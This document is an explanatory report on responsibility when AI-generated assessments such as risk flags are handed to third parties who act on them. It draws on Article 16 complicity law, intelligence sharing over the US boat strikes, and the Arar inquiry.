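# Responsibility for AI outputs handed to third parties who act on them

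## What happens when an AI assessment passes to someone else who acts on it?

An AI assessment is an output about a person, place or event that someone may act on, such as a credit score, face match, fraud alert, target nomination or written judgement. Often one organisation produces the assessment and another acts on it. Lenders buy scores from credit bureaus, police forces receive alerts from technology companies, and intelligence services trade reports with foreign services. The organisation that acts may have different rules, weaker oversight or different aims, and the person it acts against has usually never dealt with the supplier. There is no settled view of how much responsibility the supplier still has after handing over the assessment.

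Police and immigration agents already receive AI assessments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether that number is high. According to Gizmodo, software flags conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and a human reviewer reads them and can contact the police on finding an imminent threat. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. The tool maps possible deportation targets and attaches a "confidence score" to each person's address, according to the manual that the news site 404 Media published in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security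 replied when Fortune (2026) asked how ICE uses the tool.

### A flag on a traveller

Because so little about real cases is public, an invented one is easier to reason about. Company A sells risk screening to border authorities. Its model flags a traveller as linked to smuggling, with a score of 82 out of 100, and the company attaches three conditions: the flag is only a lead for further inquiry, the company validated the model only on one country's port records, and the flag expires in 30 days. The flag goes to Agency B, whose rules require a person to review every flag. Agency B passes it to Service C, a foreign border service whose officers are allowed to detain someone on a flag alone, and they detain the traveller.

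Company A is the *provider*, which supplies the assessment, and Agency B is the *recipient*, which receives it and can act on it. When Agency B forwards the flag to Service C, Agency B also becomes a provider, with Service C as its recipient. The traveller is the *affected person*, the person the recipient makes a decision about. A *handover* is the point at which the assessment leaves the provider's rules and oversight and enters the recipient's. This chain has two handovers. Agency B's review rule does not apply after the second, because it binds only Agency B's staff.

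Company A's three conditions are *caveats*, which are conditions or warnings attached to an assessment that limit how others may use it or pass it on. An *assurance* is a recipient's promise, made before the handover, about how it will act. For example, Agency B might have asked Service C to promise that an officer would interview the traveller and check the records before any detention. Unlike an assurance, a caveat can exist without anyone agreeing to it.

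Other sources use "provider" and "recipient" differently. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more narrowly, for the developer of an AI system, so forwarding a flag would not by itself make Agency B a provider. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "recipient" for the person at the end of the chain who experiences the AI's action, here the traveller.

### Four questions that people run together

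Once the traveller has been detained, people will ask whose fault it is. That question includes at least four others: whether the assessment was sound, whether it was right to hand it over, who is responsible for what Service C did, and who compensates the traveller.

Whether an assessment is sound depends on what it is for. A flag can justify checking someone's shipping records without coming close to justifying locking them up. A sound assessment can also turn out to be false, just as a competent forecast of rain is sometimes followed by sun.

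Whether the handover was right depends mostly on what Agency B knew about Service C. If Agency B knew that Service C detains people without review and holds them for months without a hearing, it has a good deal to explain even if the flag is correct and the traveller does smuggle. Suppose instead that the flag is false, but Agency B had checked it, passed on all three caveats, and received an assurance from Service C, which had always kept its word. If Service C then breaks its promise, it is hard to say what Agency B did wrong.

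Answering for an act is more specific than having contributed to it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Saying who answers for an act therefore always requires saying to whom. Service C's officers may have to answer to their own courts for the detention. Agency B may have to answer to its own parliament for a different act, its decision to send the flag.

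Compensation does not always come from whoever was responsible. An insurer or a public fund may pay though it did nothing wrong, and a plainly culpable service may pay nothing because the traveller has no court in which to sue it. He might also want more than money. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to a harm: halting it, correcting it, compensating for it, and mitigating it before it occurs. Service C can halt the harm by releasing the traveller. Correcting it would mean finding and deleting the flag in every database that now holds a copy, and Service C needs help from Agency B and perhaps from others to do that.

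The questions need to be kept apart because an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. The barriers are the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed that no one stands out; the habit of blaming bugs; scapegoating; and ownership without liability, where a firm takes the benefits of a system and disclaims its harms. All four could appear in the traveller's case. Service C could answer a question about soundness, by saying "the model made an error", to avoid explaining why it detained anyone on a flag alone. Agency B could point to the clerk who reviewed the flag, and Company A to its contract.

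### How a flag differs from an analyst's report

States and companies shared judgements about people long before AI, and much of the law on this practice developed around reports that people wrote. Some features of AI output fit that practice poorly.

If an analyst writes that a traveller is "probably linked to smuggling", a colleague can call her and ask which source she relied on, what she left out, and whether she would still write the same thing today. The score of 82 has no author who can be questioned in this way. Company A's engineers can describe how they built the model, but that does not tell them why it singled out this traveller. A language model will give reasons for its assessment if asked, but Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth". The software also cannot take the analyst's place before a forum because, as Nguyen and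 colleagues point out, no one can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse. The difference is partly one of degree, since intelligence reports also circulate without names on them and analysts also get things wrong. But a report has an author, and with enough effort someone can usually find her.

Service C cannot tell from the number alone what it means, though it looks more exact than "probably". It could be a probability, meaning that about 82 of every 100 travellers with this score have some link to smuggling. It could be a rank, meaning that this traveller looks riskier than 82 per cent of those screened. If only one traveller in several thousand smuggles, a traveller with that rank may still be very unlikely to be smuggling. It could also be a raw figure from inside the model that someone rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Even a true probability holds only for people like those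 in the test data, which in this case came from one country's ports.

ELITE shows another way to misread a score. *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* (2026) reports that its score, out of 100, expresses confidence in where a person lives. An officer in a hurry could mistake a high score for evidence that ICE has grounds to deport that person, which the score does not measure. Researchers have some evidence on how often flags are wrong and how often reviewers notice.

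Providers also regularly update their models, and customers may be unable to see the change or reassess the system after it (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*). Suppose the traveller's lawyer asks for a new assessment three months later, and Company A runs the same records through its current version and gets 61. That does not prove that the 82 was a mistake, and nobody can rerun the original assessment unless the company kept the old version. A 30-day expiry deals with part of this problem, but only if Service C's database has a field for expiry dates.

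Finally, AI can produce assessments in bulk with little effort. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child-exploitation material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day from one company to one recipient. If Agency B received flags at that rate and its staff spent ten minutes on each, the review rule would occupy about fifteen people full time. An agency with three reviewers would have to hire more, stop forwarding most flags, or give each flag only a cursory review. Quick review is especially worrying when the meaning of the evidence depends on context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people raise violence with ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons as well as dangerous ones.

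### Handing over an output and handing over the model

So far, Company A has supplied one flag about one person. Its position would be quite different if it had supplied the means of making flags instead.

A provider that hands over a single assessment can know whom it concerns and write suitable caveats, but cannot easily withdraw it afterwards. If Company A handed over a copy of the model instead, Service C could screen anyone it liked, feed in kinds of records that Company A never tested, and choose its own threshold for detention, all without Company A seeing. A caveat about one traveller would not cover these uses, so the sensible question before the handover would be what Service C might do with the model over several years.

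Most commercial AI falls between these cases. The provider keeps the model on its own computers, and customers send data and receive results through an interface. Cobbe and colleagues stress how much power this leaves with the provider, who can change the terms, alter the service or withdraw it at will. They also found that providers typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend. The provider's control doesn't extend to results it has already delivered, so if Company A cuts Agency B off, the flag that Agency B forwarded will still be in Service C's files.

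Hopkins and colleagues point out that one AI system's output increasingly feeds another, which makes results hard to trace because many different inputs can lead to the same one. If Service C has its own watch-list model, the model may combine the 82 with forty other variables to produce a "high" rating. No one who sees that rating can trace it back to Company A's flag, let alone to the caveat about port records.

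### Who knows of a risk and who can prevent it

In each of these arrangements, the people who know about a danger tend not to be the ones who could avert it. Reed and colleagues describe this pattern in AI supply chains, the series of organisations that build, adapt and use a system. Developers know their models' limits but not how others will use them, and users who know their own purposes may not know those limits. Firms sometimes withhold what they know for commercial confidentiality, and sometimes they have not noticed a risk they created. Other risks arise only when components from different firms are combined, so no one could have known about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues call the result accountability fragmentation, in which several organisations shape an outcome and it makes little sense to hold any one of them wholly responsible.

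The traveller's case divides up like this.

| | What they know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | The model's test data and its known errors | Withhold weak flags, refuse a customer |
| Agency B | Its own review, and something of Service C's habits | Decline to forward, ask for an assurance |
| Service C | What it will do with a flag | Interview the traveller before detaining him |
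| The traveller | Whether the flag is true | Almost nothing |

Company A may not even know that Service C exists. Cobbe and colleagues call the point in a chain beyond which an actor cannot see the accountability horizon, and they place it one or two steps from the actor. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical studies, reports the same split between model developers and the firms that build applications on their models, but notes that the studies gave supply chains relatively little attention. Outside researchers also have trouble seeing these relationships. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They caution that such documents omit private deals, so an undisclosed arrangement between two border services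 would be unlikely to appear. Secrecy among governments shortens the horizon further, which is part of why NATO has difficulty sharing AI-generated intelligence.

One option is to assign the duty to the developer, on the grounds that it has the most technical power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar view. For nearly all of 24 risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible. However, the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating could reflect any of them. It also covered broad types of risk, so it offers little guidance on a chain where Agency B could have discovered the decisive fact, that Service C detains on a flag alone, and Company A probably could not. Reed and colleagues prefer to leave the main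 responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, and to give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

The traveller's row in the table is the hardest to improve. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a provider may give his position little weight. It compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with what the companies involved told investors in US securities filings before and after each incident. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. The filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures, which hurt the company directly, but of only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. They did cover some discrimination and privacy incidents, for which the people affected can hold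 the company to account. Companies may also be working on risks that they don't mention to investors. But if the pattern carries over, the detention will concern Company A's management mainly to the extent that somebody can make the company pay for it, so who compensates the traveller could affect whether the same thing happens to someone else.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this can be fixed. Hopkins and colleagues argue that people built these supply chains and can design them better. Nguyen and colleagues hold that in some arrangements accountability is impossible however hard anyone tries, because no actor capable of answering exists, though it may become possible if the arrangement itself changes. The traveller's chain is not as bad as that, because it consists of three identifiable organisations, but it may lack a forum with the power to summon all of them.

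## When is a state responsible for what a partner does with its intelligence?

International law has a rule for one of the two handovers in the traveller's case, the one from Agency B to Service C. The two belong to different states, and a state that helps another to break international law can be responsible for that help, which lawyers call *complicity*. The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted Article 16 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Article 16 covers only help from one state to another, so it does not apply to Company A, and it would not apply to Agency B if Agency B passed the flag to a militia.

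### The elements of Article 16

In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, Milanovic (2021) sets out what someone would have to prove to hold a state responsible for helping a partner commit a wrongful act. The state must have actively helped, since failing to restrain a partner is not enough. The partner must then have committed the act, and the help must have contributed to it significantly, though it need not have been essential. Trivial or incidental help doesn't count. Milanovic's examples of intelligence that can meet this test include telling a partner where to find someone whom it goes on to detain, and telling interrogators that a prisoner has an irrational fear of insects, after which they shut him in a box with some. The flag on the traveller would also meet the test, since Service C's officers had no other reason to hold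 him. It would have contributed little if they had already decided to detain him over a forged passport.

The same obligation must also bind both states, though it may come from different sources. This condition is met if one treaty forbids Agency B's state to detain people arbitrarily and another forbids Service C's state to do so.

A state that meets all these conditions is responsible for its own help but not for the wrong itself, so Agency B's state would be responsible only for forwarding the flag. This distinction sometimes makes no practical difference, but it can matter a great deal when a court sets compensation, because the helping state does not automatically owe compensation for everything its partner did.

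The remaining element is fault, meaning what the helping state must have known, intended or risked. A state has no mind, so lawyers look at the officials who act for it. Their rank is irrelevant, so an intelligence officer's knowledge can count as the state's even if the minister knew nothing. A court need not identify the officer by name. The officer must know the facts, but a mistaken belief that the partner's conduct was lawful is no excuse.

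### Knowledge or intent

The main dispute about Article 16, which the Commission caused, is how much fault the article requires. Under its text, a state is responsible if it helps "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". In the commentary, however, the Commission wrote that the state must help "with a view to facilitating the commission of that act". Elsewhere in the commentary, it wrote of states that help "deliberately" and of officials who "intended" to facilitate the wrong, but it never defined intent.

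Suppose Agency B's officers know that Service C will lock the traveller up without a hearing. They regret this but forward the flag anyway because they want the smuggling route closed. Their state is complicit under a knowledge test but not under a strict intent test, since the unlawful detention was not their aim.

Those who favour a knowledge standard find it unacceptable that, if intent were required, a state could sell weapons to a government it knows will use them for war crimes and escape responsibility because it only wanted the money. They add that the text of the articles should prevail over the commentaries because the Commission scrutinises it more closely. Customary international criminal law also makes knowing assistance a crime, and they think it would be odd if an official could go to prison for helping while the state that employed him had done nothing wrong.

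The narrow reading is stronger than the arms example suggests. Article 16 applies to every rule of international law, including those on trade and investment, so a knowledge test would cover much ordinary cooperation that nobody thinks shameful. Criminal law protects a much smaller set of interests and may need different standards. Customary law also depends on what states do, and states have often helped partners with bad records. James Crawford, the Commission's last rapporteur on the subject, defended the intent requirement as a way to make a fairly new principle acceptable to governments. Most governments have never stated a view on the fault element, which makes it hard to show that they accepted anything broader. Milanovic largely concedes this last point. He presents his own reading as an argument about what the rule should be, and accepts that whoever wants a broader fault element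 has the heavier burden of proof.

The ICJ left the question open in 2007, when it ruled on Serbia's part in the Srebrenica genocide of July 1995. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb forces substantial political, military and financial aid. The judges held that an accomplice must at least know of the killers' genocidal intent, and they were not satisfied that Belgrade did, partly because the killers had made the decision only shortly before. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether knowledge would have been enough. They did hold Serbia responsible for breaching its separate duty to prevent genocide, which arises once a state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk.

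Milanovic thinks that the choice between knowledge and intent is a false one, and that any of three kinds of fault should do:

- *Direct intent*: the officials' aim is to help the wrong along. It then makes no difference how likely they thought it was. Someone who hands a would-be killer an old gun with one bullet, hoping it will work, is an accomplice if it does.
- *Indirect intent*: the officials are practically certain that the partner will commit the wrong and practically certain that it will use their help to do so, and they help anyway. Many legal systems already treat a person who blows up a train to kill one passenger as intending the other deaths.
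- *Wilful blindness*: the officials lack that certainty only because they deliberately avoided information that would have given it to them.

Carelessness does not make a state complicit under Article 16, so Agency B's state is not complicit if its officers could have learned about Service C's habits but never thought to ask. Milanovic argues that a "should have known" test presumes a duty to investigate, which states would never accept for every rule of international law. He is less definite about what counts as "practically certain". Officials who are 95 per cent sure presumably know, but he sees no clear line between that and 90 or 75 per cent. He expects judges to find knowledge more readily where the wrong is grave.

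The scheme keeps the narrow camp's term "intent" but counts foresight as a form of it, which gives the knowledge camp most of what it wanted. A defender of the narrow reading could fairly complain that this settles the argument by definition. But requiring two certainties does answer the worry about ordinary cooperation, because officials are seldom certain of both.

### When a risk is enough

Officials usually know only that there is a risk. Agency B might know that Service C treats some detainees badly but be unable to tell, even after investigating, whether this traveller will be one of them. Article 16 would not make Agency B's state responsible in that case. Milanovic argues that, if the wrong is serious enough, the state should be responsible under more specialised bodies of law, namely humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and human rights law.

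Milanovic begins with the Geneva Conventions of 1949, whose parties promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for them. States disagree about whether this obliges them to restrain other countries' armies, but few dispute that it forbids them to assist in violations. No treaty sets the fault element of that prohibition. Milanovic proposes a sliding scale, on which more serious violations require less fault. The Article 16 standard would apply to helping a partner deny prisoners of war their sports and games, and a lower standard would apply to helping it torture them.

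States have accepted a similar rule for weapons. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government may not authorise a transfer if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for war crimes, and it must refuse if it finds an "overriding risk" of serious violations. During the drafting, the United States proposed to forbid only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" such crimes. Mexico objected that no government would admit to that purpose, and the drafters changed the test from purpose to knowledge. Human rights courts also forbid a state to deport someone to a country where they face a real risk of torture, even if the torture never happens. Milanovic sees no reason to treat intelligence more leniently than weapons when it contributes as much to the same harm.

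A state that shares intelligence despite a risk that the partner will use it to commit a violation becomes complicit only if the partner does so, whereas an unlawful arms transfer or deportation is a breach as soon as it takes place. Milanovic thinks the risk would certainly be enough if a violation was more likely than not, and that a lower but "real" or "substantial" risk probably would be too. Unlike Article 16, these specialised rules also cover help to armed groups.

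Little case law supports the human rights half of the argument. The European Court of Human Rights has held Poland, Lithuania and Romania responsible for enabling the CIA's secret detention of terrorist suspects, but those prisoners were on the three states' own territory. The traveller is abroad, and it is unsettled whether Agency B's state owes him anything under its human rights treaties. The European Court has tended to find no such obligation unless a state controls the territory or the person. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view, which includes people whose right to life a state's activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

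The case of Abdel Hakim Belhaj shows how this uncertainty can affect a person. In 2004 Britain's secret services gave the CIA and Libya information about him. Malaysian and then Thai officials arrested him, and US officials took him to Libya, where his captors tortured him and his pregnant wife. In 2018 the British government apologised to the couple and paid his wife £500,000. It admitted no legal liability and did not accept that the human rights treaties covered them, although its statement that "We should have done more to reduce the risk" sounds like an admission of risk-based complicity.

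### Assurances, and the harm of stopping

Suppose Agency B obtains Service C's promise to interview the traveller before any detention. Milanovic explains that such an assurance matters because it can change what the officials believe, though it is not a defence in itself. If they have good reason to trust the promise, it may reduce a practical certainty to a risk, or a substantial risk to a small one, and they may share the intelligence if this brings it below the relevant threshold. If the threshold is one of risk and the promise does not bring the risk below it, they must stop sharing. A promise that turns out to be worthless does not prove that the officials were complicit, since they may honestly have relied on it. But asking for a promise shows that they saw some danger, so they can hardly claim later that they were unaware of it.

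A partner's record is the best guide to whether it will keep its promises. In 2019 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, whose air campaign in Yemen had killed many civilians. Ministers had relied partly on training and high-level Saudi assurances, but had not tried to decide whether particular past attacks were unlawful. The court held that this was irrational because, if violations had continued despite earlier assurances, that bore directly on whether to believe new ones. The government then carried out the assessment, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, and reaffirmed that Saudi Arabia had "a genuine intent and the capacity to comply".

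A partner's promises about how it will use a piece of intelligence are also weak because the state cannot take the intelligence back. A state can stop supplying ammunition, but it cannot make a partner forget where someone lives. Milanovic therefore expects officials' assessments to depend mainly on whether the partner intends a wrong, because a partner that does will almost inevitably use any information that helps it commit that wrong.

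Ending intelligence sharing can also do harm. During the war against Islamic State, American and British officials shared intelligence with Iraqi forces and militias, some of which might torture the fighters they captured. Withholding it might have prolonged the war and caused other deaths. Milanovic doubts that the law lets a state weigh one risk against the other. Where officials foresee serious violations, he would either forbid such weighing or make the case for it exceptionally hard to establish, because otherwise every government would claim to serve the greater good and the rule would have no effect. He would never let a remote hope of saving lives in the long run outweigh an immediate risk of torture. In an extreme case, a state might invoke one of international law's general defences, such as distress or necessity, but their conditions are very strict.

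In a 2020 case about evidence that Britain had sent to the United States, Lord Hodge of the UK Supreme Court imagined a minister who could prevent a terrorist attack by warning another government, but only by exposing a prisoner there to the death penalty. He thought the minister's duty to protect life would require weighing the threat of the attack against the danger to the prisoner. In deportation cases, the European Court of Human Rights refuses to weigh anything against a real risk of torture, while Canada's Supreme Court has left open the possibility of deportation in exceptional cases. Courts have yet to rule on whether states may weigh these risks when they share intelligence.

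### Before the act and after it

The idea of direct intent is of little use to officials deciding whether to share intelligence, because none of them will write in the file that the purpose is to help with torture. They can, however, estimate the probability that sharing will contribute to torture. US intelligence analysts have an official scale on which "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. The estimate will often be rough, and Milanovic sees little practical difference between the two levels.

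A court or inquiry looking back knows whether the harm happened and whether the intelligence contributed. It may know less than the officials did about everything else, because governments rarely give their secret files to an international body. It has to work out what the officials believed at the time without relying on hindsight. Purpose becomes useful again at this stage because judges can infer it from conduct, and much more easily when the conduct forms a pattern. In 2018 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee counted 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel went on supplying questions or intelligence after they knew or suspected mistreatment, or in the committee's view should have suspected it. An officer who might have been ignorant in the first of those cases could hardly still have been ignorant by the last. Even so, the committee found no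 "smoking gun" to show that the agencies had overlooked the reports as a matter of policy.

The documents that would settle such questions can be hard to get. In June 2026, two Libyans who allege that MI5 and MI6 shared intelligence that led to their torture were still trying to obtain papers (Tahir, 2026, *UK ordered to find 'Tripoli cache' of documents in Libya torture lawsuit*).

Knowledge may also be split between government departments. For example, the US State Department might know that a partner abuses prisoners, and the CIA might know which unit does it, while the Defense Department approves the sharing without knowing either fact. Some American courts combine what a company's employees know and attribute all of it to the company. Milanovic rejects this approach for complicity because nobody put the pieces together and saw the danger, so treating the state as knowing would in effect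 punish it for negligence. His position is consistent, but it rewards governments whose departments don't share information, unless somebody can show that they withheld it from each other on purpose.

### The US boat strikes

Several of the United States' closest partners have faced these questions since September 2025. On 2 September the US armed forces began bombing small boats they suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. Britain had for years passed on intelligence that helped the US Coast Guard intercept such boats, and the same information could now help to kill the people on board.

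Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence with the US because it believed US attacks on boats in the Caribbean were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Britain withheld drug-trafficking intelligence from its Caribbean territories, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the CNN story false without saying why, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that Downing Street did not deny it. Colombia's president announced a suspension until the strikes ended. The Netherlands reportedly cut back too, for fear that its intelligence would contribute to human rights violations or even reach Russia. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but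 told Washington not to use Canadian information for the strikes.

In *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, published in Just Security that November, the international lawyers Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman set out the legal case for stopping such support. By then, 20 strikes had killed 83 people. They argued that after so many strikes, and an open announcement of more, no state that shared intelligence about boats or traffickers in the region could plead ignorance, and that such a state would meet even the demanding fault element of Article 16.

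All of this depends on the strikes being unlawful, which the US government denies. According to its critics, the government's position is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were "unlawful combatants". In an armed conflict, a state may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. If that position is correct, a partner that helps to find the boats is not assisting an unlawful act, and Article 16 does not apply. A Pentagon spokesperson said that lawyers throughout the chain of command had reviewed the operations and that none had questioned their legality.

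Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman reply that an armed conflict with a non-state group requires intense violence and an opponent with organised armed forces. Smuggling drugs is not armed violence, and the targeted groups do not appear to have such forces. Human rights law therefore governs the strikes, and it permits killing only as a last resort against a grave threat. The United States regularly stops smugglers' boats without killing anyone, so the strikes were not a last resort. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called them extrajudicial killings. A partner that helps with the strikes cannot defend itself merely by saying it believed the American argument, because a mistake about the law does not excuse a helper.

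The argument about fault is strongest for information such as a boat's position. Indirect intent requires certainty both that the United States will go on killing people in this way and that it will use a given report to do so. The record of strikes establishes only the first, and the second depends on what the report contains. A boat's course and speed could lead to a strike within hours, whereas a study of a cartel's bank accounts might never contribute to one. The three lawyers acknowledge that the content matters, and they argue for something narrower than a duty to end all cooperation.

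They also doubt that assurances would help, which matters for Canada's choice. If American forces respect the Canadian caveat, Canada's information contributes to no killing, so the question of complicity does not arise. But Canada has to trust one part of the US armed services not to use what another part has learned, and may have no way to check. Britain and Colombia chose the legally safer course, but this meant losing intelligence that might have led to arrests.

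The campaign continued after the suspensions. *Killing Spree* (2026), a report by the Latin America human rights group WOLA, counted 221 deaths in just under eleven months. After a two-month lull, the strikes resumed in August 2026 under a new US task force that was to work with allies in the region (The Irish Times, *US military kills two people in attack on boat in Pacific*, 2026). By late October, more than 70 strikes had killed at least 240 people (CBS News, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*). Another strike killed six on 30 November (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026).

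A state that withholds intelligence may still be responsible for other kinds of help. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, used defence ministry records to show that British personnel were aboard US Navy vessels in the Caribbean during the campaign. Their presence alone would not make Britain complicit, but their actions aboard might if those actions contributed significantly to a strike.

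### Ramstein and the war with Iran

German courts have considered a similar problem under a different duty, the state's duty to protect people. The US air base at Ramstein relays data for controlling drones, and Yemenis whose relatives had died in a US strike wanted the German government to do more to stop this use of the base. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if the danger is sufficiently connected to German state authority and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. The court did not find such a risk.

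This ruling concerned Germany's constitutional duty to protect life, so it does not settle what Article 16 requires. The German test does not require proof that officials intended to help, but it does require more than a single unlawful killing. One killing is enough under Article 16 if the officials had the necessary intent.

The question came up again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Tjorben Studt argues that the attack was an act of aggression and that helping with it risks complicity. If Ramstein relayed data for drone strikes on Iran, he thinks the German test might now give the opposite result, because each strike would be part of an unlawful war. Spain refused to let its bases be used for any purpose inconsistent with the UN Charter. Britain reportedly let US forces use its bases only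 for defensive action against Iranian missile sites that had been used against regional allies.

Studt gives that British condition no weight. He argues that because the whole war is unlawful, no strike within it can count as purely defensive. If he is right, caveats about use matter much less in a war of aggression than in the Caribbean, where the same tip can lead to an arrest or a killing. A defender of the British position could answer that Iran's attacks on civilian sites in the Gulf states were unlawful, as Studt accepts, and that those states were entitled to help in stopping them.

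His discussion of Russia comes closest to intelligence sharing. Russia has allegedly given Iran satellite images that help it find American targets. If Iran uses an image to hit a military target in lawful self-defence, Russia has not assisted a wrongful act. Russia could be complicit, however, if it knows that Iran will use the image for an unlawful reprisal. Even when Iran acts lawfully, Russia may violate the law of neutrality, which traditionally forbids outsiders to support either side, whether or not that side is acting lawfully.

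### Assessments that no official has read

In all these cases an official could have looked at what the state was sending. Suppose instead that Agency B connects Company A's model directly to Service C's database, and the model sends 10,000 flags a year that no one in Agency B reads. Suppose also that Service C unlawfully detains one flagged traveller in fifty. Milanovic did not write about AI, so what follows extends his reasoning to a new case.

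The answer seems to depend on whether a court looks at a single flag or at the connection as a whole. Any one flag has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an unlawful detention, which is far from practical certainty and arguably too low even for a risk-based test. But the connection as a whole can be expected to lead to about 200 unlawful detentions a year, so an official who knows the rate can be practically certain that some will occur, even if nobody in Agency B has heard of the traveller.

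There are good grounds for looking at the connection, because the human decision was to set it up and keep it running. Milanovic also notes that an accomplice need not foresee the time, place or number of the crimes, so long as he knows their general type. Once a clear pattern of violations has emerged, Milanovic rejects the excuse that a state meant only to support a partner's wider war effort. The objection is that almost any large exchange of information will contribute to some wrong somewhere. If certainty that some wrong would result were always enough for responsibility, states would have to end much useful cooperation, a result the narrow reading of Article 16 was meant to avoid. A court might respond by asking how common and how grave the wrongs are, and whether Agency B could have held back the flags most likely to lead to them.

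Leaving the flags unread is not enough to show wilful blindness, because the officials must have avoided information in order not to know. An agency that automates its flags because it has only three reviewers for 10,000 flags has a different reason. The information must also have been enough to remove the officials' doubt, and reading a flag would not do that, because a score of 82 contains nothing about how Service C treats detainees. Stronger evidence of wilful blindness would be that Agency B declined reports on what had happened to earlier travellers, or switched off a log of outcomes after a lawyer warned what it might contain.

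The case is harder if the software itself detects the pattern. Suppose a monitoring model compares the flags with news reports and issues a warning that Service C is holding people without hearings, but nobody opens it. Milanovic objected to adding up scattered knowledge partly because no one had analysed it. In this case the software has analysed it, but no official knows the result. On his account a state's knowledge is always some person's knowledge, so the warning would not count unless officials had left it unopened on purpose. A government could then reduce its exposure by employing fewer people to read warnings.

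A state can also be responsible for how it hands over intelligence, whatever the partner then does with it. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Milanovic 2021) describes one such rule, which the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Big Brother Watch v. UK* for material collected by bulk interception of communications. Before a state passes this material to a foreign partner, its law must set out when it may do so, and it must ensure that the partner can store the material securely and will restrict its onward disclosure. The transfers must also be subject to independent control. The partner need not offer equal protection, and the state need not obtain a new assurance before every transfer. In a companion case, Sweden lost partly because its law did not require its agencies to consider whether a partner had even minimum safeguards. The court did not have to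 establish what any partner had done with the material or what any Swedish official had known.

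## What must an agency check before it passes intelligence on?

On 26 September 2002, American officials arrested Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, while he was changing planes in New York. Twelve days later they sent him against his will to Syria, his country of birth, where military intelligence officers tortured him and imprisoned him for nearly a year. None of the three countries ever charged him with an offence. The Arar Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, then examined what Canadian officials had done. Its *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006) is an unusually detailed account of how one state's description of a person can cause harm when another state acts on it.

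### What the police told the Americans

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, set up a unit to investigate another man, Abdullah Almalki. That October, officers watched Arar meet Almalki at an Ottawa café and walk with him in the rain for 20 minutes. They then learned that Arar had named Almalki as his emergency contact on a rental form. O'Connor thought this was reason enough to look into Arar. The unit classed him as a "person of interest", meaning someone who might have useful information, and never as a suspect.

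The unit described Arar differently to the Americans. In a request to put him and his wife on a US border watch list, it called them "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". This description had no basis. Other documents called Arar a suspect or a target, and one placed him in a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates". On the day of his arrest, the unit faxed the FBI questions to ask him and added that he had been near Washington on 11 September 2001, had refused an interview, and had suddenly left Canada soon afterwards. In fact, he had not been near Washington. He had agreed to an interview on conditions that the police would not accept, and he left Canada five months later.

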